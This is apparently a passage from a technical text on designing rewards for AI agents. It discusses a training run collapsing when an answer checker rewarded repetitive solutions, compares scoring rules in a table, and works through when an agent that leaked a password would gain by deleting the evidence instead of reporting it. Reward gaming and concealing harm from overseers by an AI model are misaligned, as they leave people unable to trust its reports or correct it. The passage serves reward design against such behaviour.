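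Checking only the final answer can also disrupt training. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, the answer-checking program began accepting long, highly repetitive solutions because their answers were correct, and training collapsed within five updates. The process rewards didn't help because the process reward model's training data contained no such repetition.

Scoring a trajectory by the worst thing that happened penalises harmless mistakes that the agent has fixed, so Wang and colleagues use different rules for different situations. They judge safety by the worst episode in the transcript. When a tool fails, they give the highest marks to agents that diagnose the problem and recover.

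The same division could work for rewards. The final state would determine the score for anything the agent can undo, and the transcript would determine the penalty for anything it can't. The table compares three rules using invented numbers. The final-state check gives 1 if a correct report exists and 0 otherwise. The worst-step rule gives −1 if any step was wrong or harmful and 1 otherwise.

| What the agent does | Final-state check | Worst step | Final state, minus 10 for irreversible harm |
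|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a correct report | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Makes an error in the report and fixes it | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Writes the report and deletes it | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Writes the report, leaks a password and deletes the email | 1 | −1 | −9 |

Only the last rule accepts the corrected report and penalises the leak. To apply it, the scorer needs a log that the agent can't edit, and must find the harmful event in it. Judges are least reliable on long transcripts, so it makes sense to use a program where possible. For example, a program can search every outgoing message for the password.

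The designer must also decide what the agent should do after it has caused irreversible harm. If the penalty is fixed, the agent gains nothing by reporting the leak or changing the password. Wang and colleagues give slightly more credit for stopping late than for not stopping, scoring an agent 2 out of 5 if it makes progress towards something harmful and then refuses, and 1 if it fully complies.

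Suppose the agent gets back 4 of the 10 points if it reports the leak and changes the password. Its score is then 1 − 10 + 4 = −5, so leaking still lowers its score. If it deletes the email instead, and the scorer detects this with probability p, its expected score is 1 − 10p. Hiding the leak therefore scores higher on average than reporting it unless the scorer detects more than 60% of hidden leaks. An extra 10-point penalty for detected concealment lowers that threshold to 30%.
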